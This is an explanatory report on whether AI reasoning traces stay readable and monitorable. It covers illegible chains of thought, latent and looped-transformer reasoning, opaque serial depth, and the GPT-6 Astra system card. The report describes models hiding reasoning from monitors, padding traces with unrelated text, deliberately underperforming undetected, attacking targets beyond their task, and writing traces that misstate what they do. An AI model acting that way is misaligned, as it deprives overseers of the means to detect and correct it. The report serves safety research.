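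1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21. Answer: 21.

A model that has come to use "fold" to mean "divide and keep the remainder" could instead write "fold, fold, fold, 21". This private shorthand saves a few more tokens, but a reader who doesn't know the new meaning can't check the work.

A length penalty counts tokens, so it rewards any kind of shortening. But it gives a model little reason to invent words, because a common English word is often a single token and an invented one usually takes several. The larger savings come from leaving out steps, dropping grammar and using one familiar word for a whole phrase. The resulting text might look like ordinary English but have a different meaning.

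Leaving out steps can make a trace less informative without making it harder to read. A three-line trace in perfect English could score high for legibility but low for completeness under the grading used by Emmons and colleagues.

Some of the text that matters most to a monitor isn't needed for a correct answer. One method described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* finds the shortest part of a trace that reaches the right answer and penalizes redundant text after it. That text may include second thoughts about whether the user wanted something else. A coding model can also pass a test without writing down that it considered cheating. Training for accuracy protects the steps the model needs, but not passages that would help someone else understand what it did.

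### Illegible reasoning in 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined the reasoning traces of 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent text in the final answer. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Harder questions also made traces less legible.

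Because the final answers were clear, a customer who sees only the answer would have no reason to complain about the reasoning. The link between legibility and difficulty also helps explain why Emmons and colleagues found that traces leading to correct answers were nearly perfectly legible.

To find out whether the illegible text was useful, the study cut off traces at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the illegible text helped the model. But the cut traces also contained less reasoning, which may explain some of the loss. A better test would replace each illegible passage with a plain-English version of about the same length. If accuracy recovered, the model would need the content but not the strange wording.

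The study discusses several explanations for the text. It might carry a hidden code, it might be left over from training because it happened to appear in successful attempts, or it might be a side effect of how developers trained the models. The explanations have different commercial consequences because a developer can remove useless text without hurting performance, but removing a code that the model relies on may hurt it.

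### Why some traces become illegible

Some researchers blame hard-to-read reasoning on reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. The reward doesn't tie words to their ordinary meanings, so a model can gradually start to use them differently. R1-Zero's mixing of languages fits this explanation, as do traces from OpenAI's o3 before its safety training, in which some words had taken on new meanings.

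The strangest text in o3's traces seems to have another cause. Strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" became much more common after safety training, during which OpenAI trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have produced a useful private vocabulary, and safety training may have later added useless repetition.

Other researchers attribute illegible text to faults in how particular companies train or run their models. They note that many other developers' models write recognizable English, including some that are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. Some critics of the 14-model study also suspected that the companies hosting R1 had run it badly. That explanation doesn't seem to have held up, but regular users of R1 still describe its traces as mostly readable, which is hard to reconcile with the study.

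Claude's legibility doesn't settle the dispute. It could mean heavy reinforcement learning leaves English intact, but it could also come from special training. Anthropic reportedly put direct training pressure on the reasoning traces of earlier Claude models, and later ones learned from those traces. Most developers disclose even less about how they train their models' reasoning. If researchers assume that every readable model had special training and every unreadable one did not, no model could count as evidence against their theory.

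Traces may also be hard to read partly because readers lack context. A person's private notes can baffle everyone else, and following a trace from a long technical task takes a great deal of context. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack found many extracts hard to follow for this reason. Davies and Bearman found plain-language translations beside some OpenAI agents' traces. If those translations were accurate, the originals had a recoverable meaning. But a trace that needs a translation still isn't readable, and the reader has to trust the translator.

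Some participants in the dispute expect economic incentives to discourage illegible text. If strange wording is less efficient than English, they argue, companies will want to remove it to save money, and good training methods should favour models that don't use it. In one OpenAI trace, the model repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which took 196 words, or roughly 260 tokens. The same repetition in each of a million tasks would cost about $2,600 at Argon's launch price, so a developer would have a reason to fix it, though not an urgent one.

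This argument applies only to illegible text that wastes tokens. If a private shorthand reaches the right answer in fewer tokens than English, the same pressure to save money will preserve it. The 53 percent fall in accuracy suggests that at least some illegible text is useful. Some of OpenAI's later models appear easier to read than o3, but GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from 2026, put non-Latin characters into its reasoning far more often than GPT-5 did.

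### How length affects monitoring

In December 2025, OpenAI published the results of 13 monitoring evaluations. Some changed one feature of a task and tested whether a monitor could tell from the model's trace why its behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem, and tested whether the monitor could identify the steps the model had taken. The rest asked the monitor to predict an outcome, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

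In almost every setting, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI warned that length limits give models an incentive to reason less, which could make monitoring harder even if the remaining text is clear.

The study found that monitorability rose at first during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and did not fall much afterwards. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

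In the same study, OpenAI compared smaller models that reason for longer with larger models at low effort, matching them by average score on science, mathematics and programming tests. The models spanned a hundredfold range of initial training computation. The smaller models were easier to monitor and lost little capability, but OpenAI's announcement gives no typical figure for the extra computation they needed.

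The size of this monitorability tax depends on the two models' token prices and how many tokens each model needs. Suppose a large model writes 3,000 tokens per task at $10 per million tokens, or $30,000 for a million tasks. A smaller model costs a quarter as much per token but needs 18,000 tokens per task, so the same work costs $45,000. The tax is $15,000, or 50 percent. If the smaller model needed only 12,000 tokens, it would cost the same as the large one, and the developer would lose only a little capability and perhaps some speed.

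OpenAI also tested a way to get more text to monitor using less compute. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and let it reason again. This improved monitoring, especially when the first trace was short. Much of the gain came from the new reasoning. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up, because the models' answers revealed less than their traces.

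A developer could therefore keep most traces short and ask follow-up questions only about suspicious cases. If a million tasks used 3,000 tokens each and 1 percent of them needed a 10,000-token follow-up, the follow-ups would add $1,000 at $10 per million tokens, while lengthening every trace to 10,000 tokens would add $70,000. This ignores the cost of rereading the earlier conversation. The developer would also still need a way to choose which tasks to investigate. OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

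### Readable text at the frontier

Gemini 4 Argon is evidence that a leading model's reasoning can still be readable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls the traces "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google also reports the kind of legibility score that Davies and Bearman recommend for all developers, which is an average on a 0-to-4 scale like that of Emmons and colleagues, assigned by a grading model calibrated against human ratings.

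The scores are Google's assessment of its own model. The recommended measure covers only tasks that the model solves, so it could miss illegible reasoning in failed attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence on legibility, but the three companies define it differently, so their results can't show whose model is easiest to read.

Readability has not made Argon easy to oversee. The same Google report says that monitoring its reasoning is "more challenging compared to past models". *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report, says that Argon can often defeat a trace monitor when it has a reason to. Google still considers trace monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google therefore has its own reason to keep the traces useful for oversight, whatever customers want.

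Google is also selling longer outputs. Argon can produce up to a million tokens in one response, up from a previous limit of 64,000, and Google says the model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens while working on a hard problem. A maximum-length response would cost $10 at the launch price. Google evidently expects some customers to pay for long reasoning on sufficiently valuable tasks, even as researchers find ways to shorten the traces for routine work.

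Hard tasks may also keep reasoning readable for a technical reason. According to thezvi, Argon performs worse on hard tasks when it tries to evade a monitor, which suggests that it needs to write out much of its real reasoning to solve them. This applies less to easy tasks, because a model can solve more of them with little or no written reasoning. Peng and colleagues could also remove the most text, without losing accuracy, from the reasoning on easy tasks.

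## Reasoning inside the network instead of in text

A model that has learned to write less still puts its main steps into the reasoning trace, at least on hard tasks. But a model could also take several steps in its internal vectors before writing anything, which researchers call latent reasoning. Nobody can yet read these vectors reliably, so a model that reasoned only in vectors would leave customers, programmers and monitors with nothing to read. In September 2026 a news report claimed that OpenAI had moved in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, which made Astra the main test so far of whether commercial incentives keep reasoning readable.

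### What a vector loses when it becomes a token

Each layer of a network turns one vector, a list of thousands of numbers, into another. The last vector determines a probability for every possible next token, but only the selected token goes back into the first layer.

Suppose a model is solving a detective story and has written "The culprit is". It assigns "Anna" a probability of 0.45 and "Ben" 0.40, and outputs "Anna". The bottom layer then receives only that name, without any indication that Ben was almost as likely, or why. Some of this information is still available to the model through its stored results for earlier tokens.

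A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a vector of 8,192 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits. A network doesn't use all of that capacity, so replacing the vector with a token loses less information than these figures imply.

### Feeding vectors back

The most direct way around this bottleneck is to skip the token. In COCONUT (Hao et al., 2024), the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into the first layer. In the detective story, that vector could carry both suspects and the reasons for suspecting each.

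Feeding vectors back also changes how training works. Picking a token breaks the mathematical link between one pass and the next, so training can only make whole pieces of text more or less likely. With COCONUT, training can adjust every number in the vector to make it more useful to the next pass. Redwood Research considers this especially likely to make reasoning hard to monitor, because nothing ties the adjusted numbers to a meaning people would recognize.

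Redwood describes several related methods. The table applies them to a model with 100 layers that takes 1,000 reasoning steps:

| What the model feeds back at each step | In the detective story | Longest chain of layers that bypasses readable text |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary token | "Anna" | 100 |
| A weighted blend of tokens | Mostly "Anna" and "Ben", in proportion to their probabilities | 100,000 |
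| A new token with no meaning in any human language | A symbol the model learned in training | 100,000 |
| The top layer's vector | Thousands of numbers | 100,000 |
| An ordinary token and the vector together | "Anna" and thousands of numbers | 100,000 |

The design in the last row, the full-bandwidth transformer, is the hardest for a customer to notice. The model still writes a trace, which may read normally, but it also passes information along a channel that nobody can read. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter traces on mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy. This effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the traces as much.

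### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer, or model with recurrent depth, still passes only tokens from one step to the next, but it does more work before writing each one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with four layers. Normally the data go through them in order, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. If the middle two layers run three times, the path becomes:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The network now has a depth of eight, although it stores the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for only four layers.

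Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind in 2025. It has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers, so its depth is 36 layers with 8 rounds of repetition and 260 with 64. In every round, the repeating layers also receive the output of the opening layers, which keeps the original input available.

The researchers varied the number of rounds at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. The model can also stop early if another round barely changes its prediction of the next token. According to Raschka, scores on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight rounds, while scores in mathematics and programming improved with more. Another study he describes found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how many facts a model could store.

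### How much computation looping saves

In his Fortune article on Astra, Kahn writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. He doesn't name the studies, and the best comparison that Raschka reviews found a much smaller reduction.

That comparison, SMELT (September 2026), matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for earlier tokens. The researchers trained models with up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to predict text as well as the ordinary ones.

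Kahn's figures may actually describe savings in stored weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. It stores about half the layer weights of a 44-layer model but needs about as much computation and as much memory for earlier tokens. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, so it stores 75 percent fewer layer weights than a model with 192 separate layers. Storing fewer weights still saves money because the model fits on fewer chips.

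In the invented example of a $1 task that takes 50 cents of computation, saving 6.8 to 18 percent on computation would be worth 3.4 to 9 cents. The developer would gain by switching unless it lost more than about 6 to 15 percent of its customers. This assumes that the cost of running the model falls by the same percentage as the cost of training it, which SMELT did not measure. The saving is far below the tenfold gain that AI safety researchers guessed reasoning outside text would bring by the time of human-level AI.

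### Why models still write their reasoning down

Latent reasoning is expensive to train. An ordinary model can train on every position in a text at once, because the whole text already exists. A model that feeds its own vectors back as input has to finish each step before it can start the next. Looping a few layers avoids most of this waiting but adds computation to every token. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass through the looped layers brought small gains but made training slower and less stable.

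Astral Codex Ten argues that reasoning in text also has an initial advantage, because human writing includes passages in which a person tries an idea, sees that it fails and tries another. No such record exists for reasoning in vectors.

Looping also competes with writing for the same computation. Suppose a developer can afford 300,000 layer runs per task:

| Rounds through a 100-layer network | Layer runs per token | Tokens the model can write |
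|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 300 |

Running the layers twice per token is worthwhile only if 1,500 better tokens get the model further than 3,000 ordinary ones. Repeating a layer reapplies the same knowledge instead of adding more, as a new layer can, so extra rounds eventually stop helping. These limits may explain why a developer would loop a few times and keep the written reasoning. But they depend on current training methods, and a better method could weaken them even if customers' preferences stayed the same.

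### Opaque serial depth

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to measure how far a design allows hidden reasoning. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. Redwood's version counts small arithmetic operations, since "layer" has no exact definition. For a standard transformer it is roughly:

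depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of vector length + log₂ of text length + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. For a text of 131,072 tokens, a model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running the whole network twice per token doubles that to 17,200. Feeding vectors back 1,000 times instead raises it to 8.6 million. Redwood found no open-weight model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000.

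A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. But a low depth doesn't guarantee a readable trace, because the number measures only what the design allows. If reinforcement learning turns a trace into gibberish, the model's depth stays the same, since Redwood still counts the tokens as text.

### What The Information reported about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this looping is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

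Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring reasoning traces was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in design. He did not deny that Astra used looping. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that an ordinary network with twice as many layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

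Geiping's looped transformer can write out its reasoning, and Astra does. Some coverage therefore overstated the change. Kahn, for example, said that the only readable output of looped transformers is the final answer.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for the sake of argument, which would give Astra at most 240. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of computation, GPT-4 would have to write at least eight tokens and Astra at least four. That is still much more text than a model that feeds back vectors would have to write, but Redwood warns against treating a doubling as minor. Depth in open-weight models has barely grown in recent years, so doubling it through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

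### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning trace. Most of the decrease occurred because Astra wrote shorter traces, or almost none, and left out evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was smaller, especially for longer traces.

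| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without a trace, measured by human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about the trace itself | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberately wrong answers caught by a monitor reading the trace, when the model was told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Long mathematics problems solved secretly during a coding task, without a monitor noticing | None | None |

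The first result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the others from OpenAI.

The second row matters because a model that can shape its trace on request might also do so to mislead a monitor. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

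OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes hid its reasoning without being told to. When researchers asked it to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, its traces became much shorter. Some successful attacks had no trace at all. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack, but actions provide less evidence when a model quietly does worse than it could. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance.

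The last row suggests that Astra can't hide reasoning that it needs to write out. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions always detected the extra work. This protection covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out.

Customers might not notice any of this from the answers. In one test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces often seemed unrelated to the opinion. Astra's final answers still acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a customer comparing answers could reasonably have found Astra more candid.

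### Whether looping caused the decline

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the decline, none of which is looping. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other models, which developers have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, improvements in the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, have made them much more capable without written reasoning.

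These causes don't rule out looping. Running layers more times before each token can also make a model more capable without written reasoning, so looping could contribute to the third cause. OpenAI's system card says the company is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its trace. It doesn't say the same about the increase in Astra's ability to work without a trace, and it says the two increases are correlated. Redwood says the cause of the decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

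Raschka thinks shorter traces mostly reflect a better model, which makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model that uses about 80 percent more tokens for similar results, and notes that few people worry Sol is much less interpretable. His explanation fits the shorter traces better than it fits the attacks on the decoy, where Astra wrote less because it knew about the monitor.

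Training can also make a trace less useful even when the design stays the same. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with correct rewards and with deliberately flawed ones. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while still discussing in their traces how to stay within the limit. Across all the tasks, a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18 percent of such cases on average.

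OpenAI could separate these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one with looping and one without. If the looped model's ability without a reasoning trace improved much more than its overall improvement would predict, looping would be the likely cause. This experiment would be expensive at frontier scale, but smaller versions would give some evidence.

### A modest change or a precedent

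Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Kokotajlo made the same point to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

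The argument against alarm is that developers have added layers for years without anyone objecting, and looping a layer is a weaker version of adding a new one. On this view, only the total depth matters. The commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming, but says the leak about its design briefly made the situation look worse than it was.

This reply doesn't answer the critics' argument about precedent. Nanbeige and ByteDance had already released small looped models, but a leading developer's success with looping would show rivals that it works at scale. Adding rounds, unlike adding layers, doesn't increase the number of weights to store, and in a model trained like Geiping's, the number of rounds is just a setting. Pachocki's factor of two describes the models OpenAI had in September 2026 and doesn't commit the company to a limit. If rivals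 adopt looping too, each developer will find it harder to hold back alone.

Understanding AI reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, around the start of October. The researchers believe they lost their jobs for pressing the company to preserve monitorability. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

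### What customers were buying

OpenAI disclosed the decline to customers in its *Safety overview* (2026), as the fifth of seven points about the launch. But the company marketed Astra on capability and good behaviour. On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its most aligned and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

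A customer may well prefer a model that misbehaves less to one whose misbehaviour is easier to detect, but it is hard to know that a model misbehaves less. UK AISI saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence of how Astra would act elsewhere.

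It is unclear whether lower monitorability lost OpenAI any business. Sales figures alone could not show this, because Astra was also more capable than its predecessor. The customers who cared most about readable reasoning had little to react to, since OpenAI had never shown them the raw traces of its hosted models. Astra's traces were shorter than Sol's, but both were hidden from buyers. Pachocki says the company hid traces mainly to protect them from pressure to look good, and only secondarily to prevent distillation.

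Astra's shorter trace was also part of its appeal. Raschka notes that Astra reaches the same accuracy as Sol with fewer tokens, and Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about their AI bills. The shorter trace is the main change that made Astra harder to monitor, but it also saves money for customers who pay by the token, as long as the price per token doesn't rise to match.

As Davies and Bearman note, scrutiny of Astra's monitorability, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, did not stop the release. This is a limited test of reputational pressure, because The Information's report came only two days before the release and the system card came out with the release. But OpenAI did not pull back afterwards either, and by the end of September it had launched dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

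OpenAI's own needs may restrain it more. The company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and that monitoring is less useful when the traces reveal less. Pachocki expects limits on how far developers can trust their monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds other ways to show that its models behave well in new situations. It is also exploring monitors that read the network's internal vectors, so it could meet its own needs without restoring the readable trace.

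### What other developers disclose

Davies and Bearman, whose audit runs to mid-October 2026, say that no leading developer has confirmed using an architecture that reasons in vectors instead of text. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning trace than an earlier Mythos model. Google rates Gemini 4 Argon's traces as legible and found that the model had no more control over them than Gemini 3.1 Pro had at the same trace length. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1.

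Some less prominent models already have designs that allow more reasoning inside the network. Google's DiffusionGemma revises a passage repeatedly while updating a set of vectors, which gives it a high opaque serial depth by Redwood's measure. Google researchers argue that they can often work out what those vectors encode, but Redwood expects this to become harder in larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 carries some information forward, which moderately increases its opaque serial depth.

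Customers can't see such differences, so any market reward for a readable design depends on disclosure, such as the outside access that Davies and Bearman recommend. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment.

Redwood Research proposes that developers report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a risky design more cheaply before it has built a product on it. Outside experts would review evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability when designing new models.

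Developers will worry that these reports could help competitors. Redwood suggests that an evaluator could verify the figures without seeing the design by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's, so that customers would know how much unreadable computation the design allows without learning how it works.
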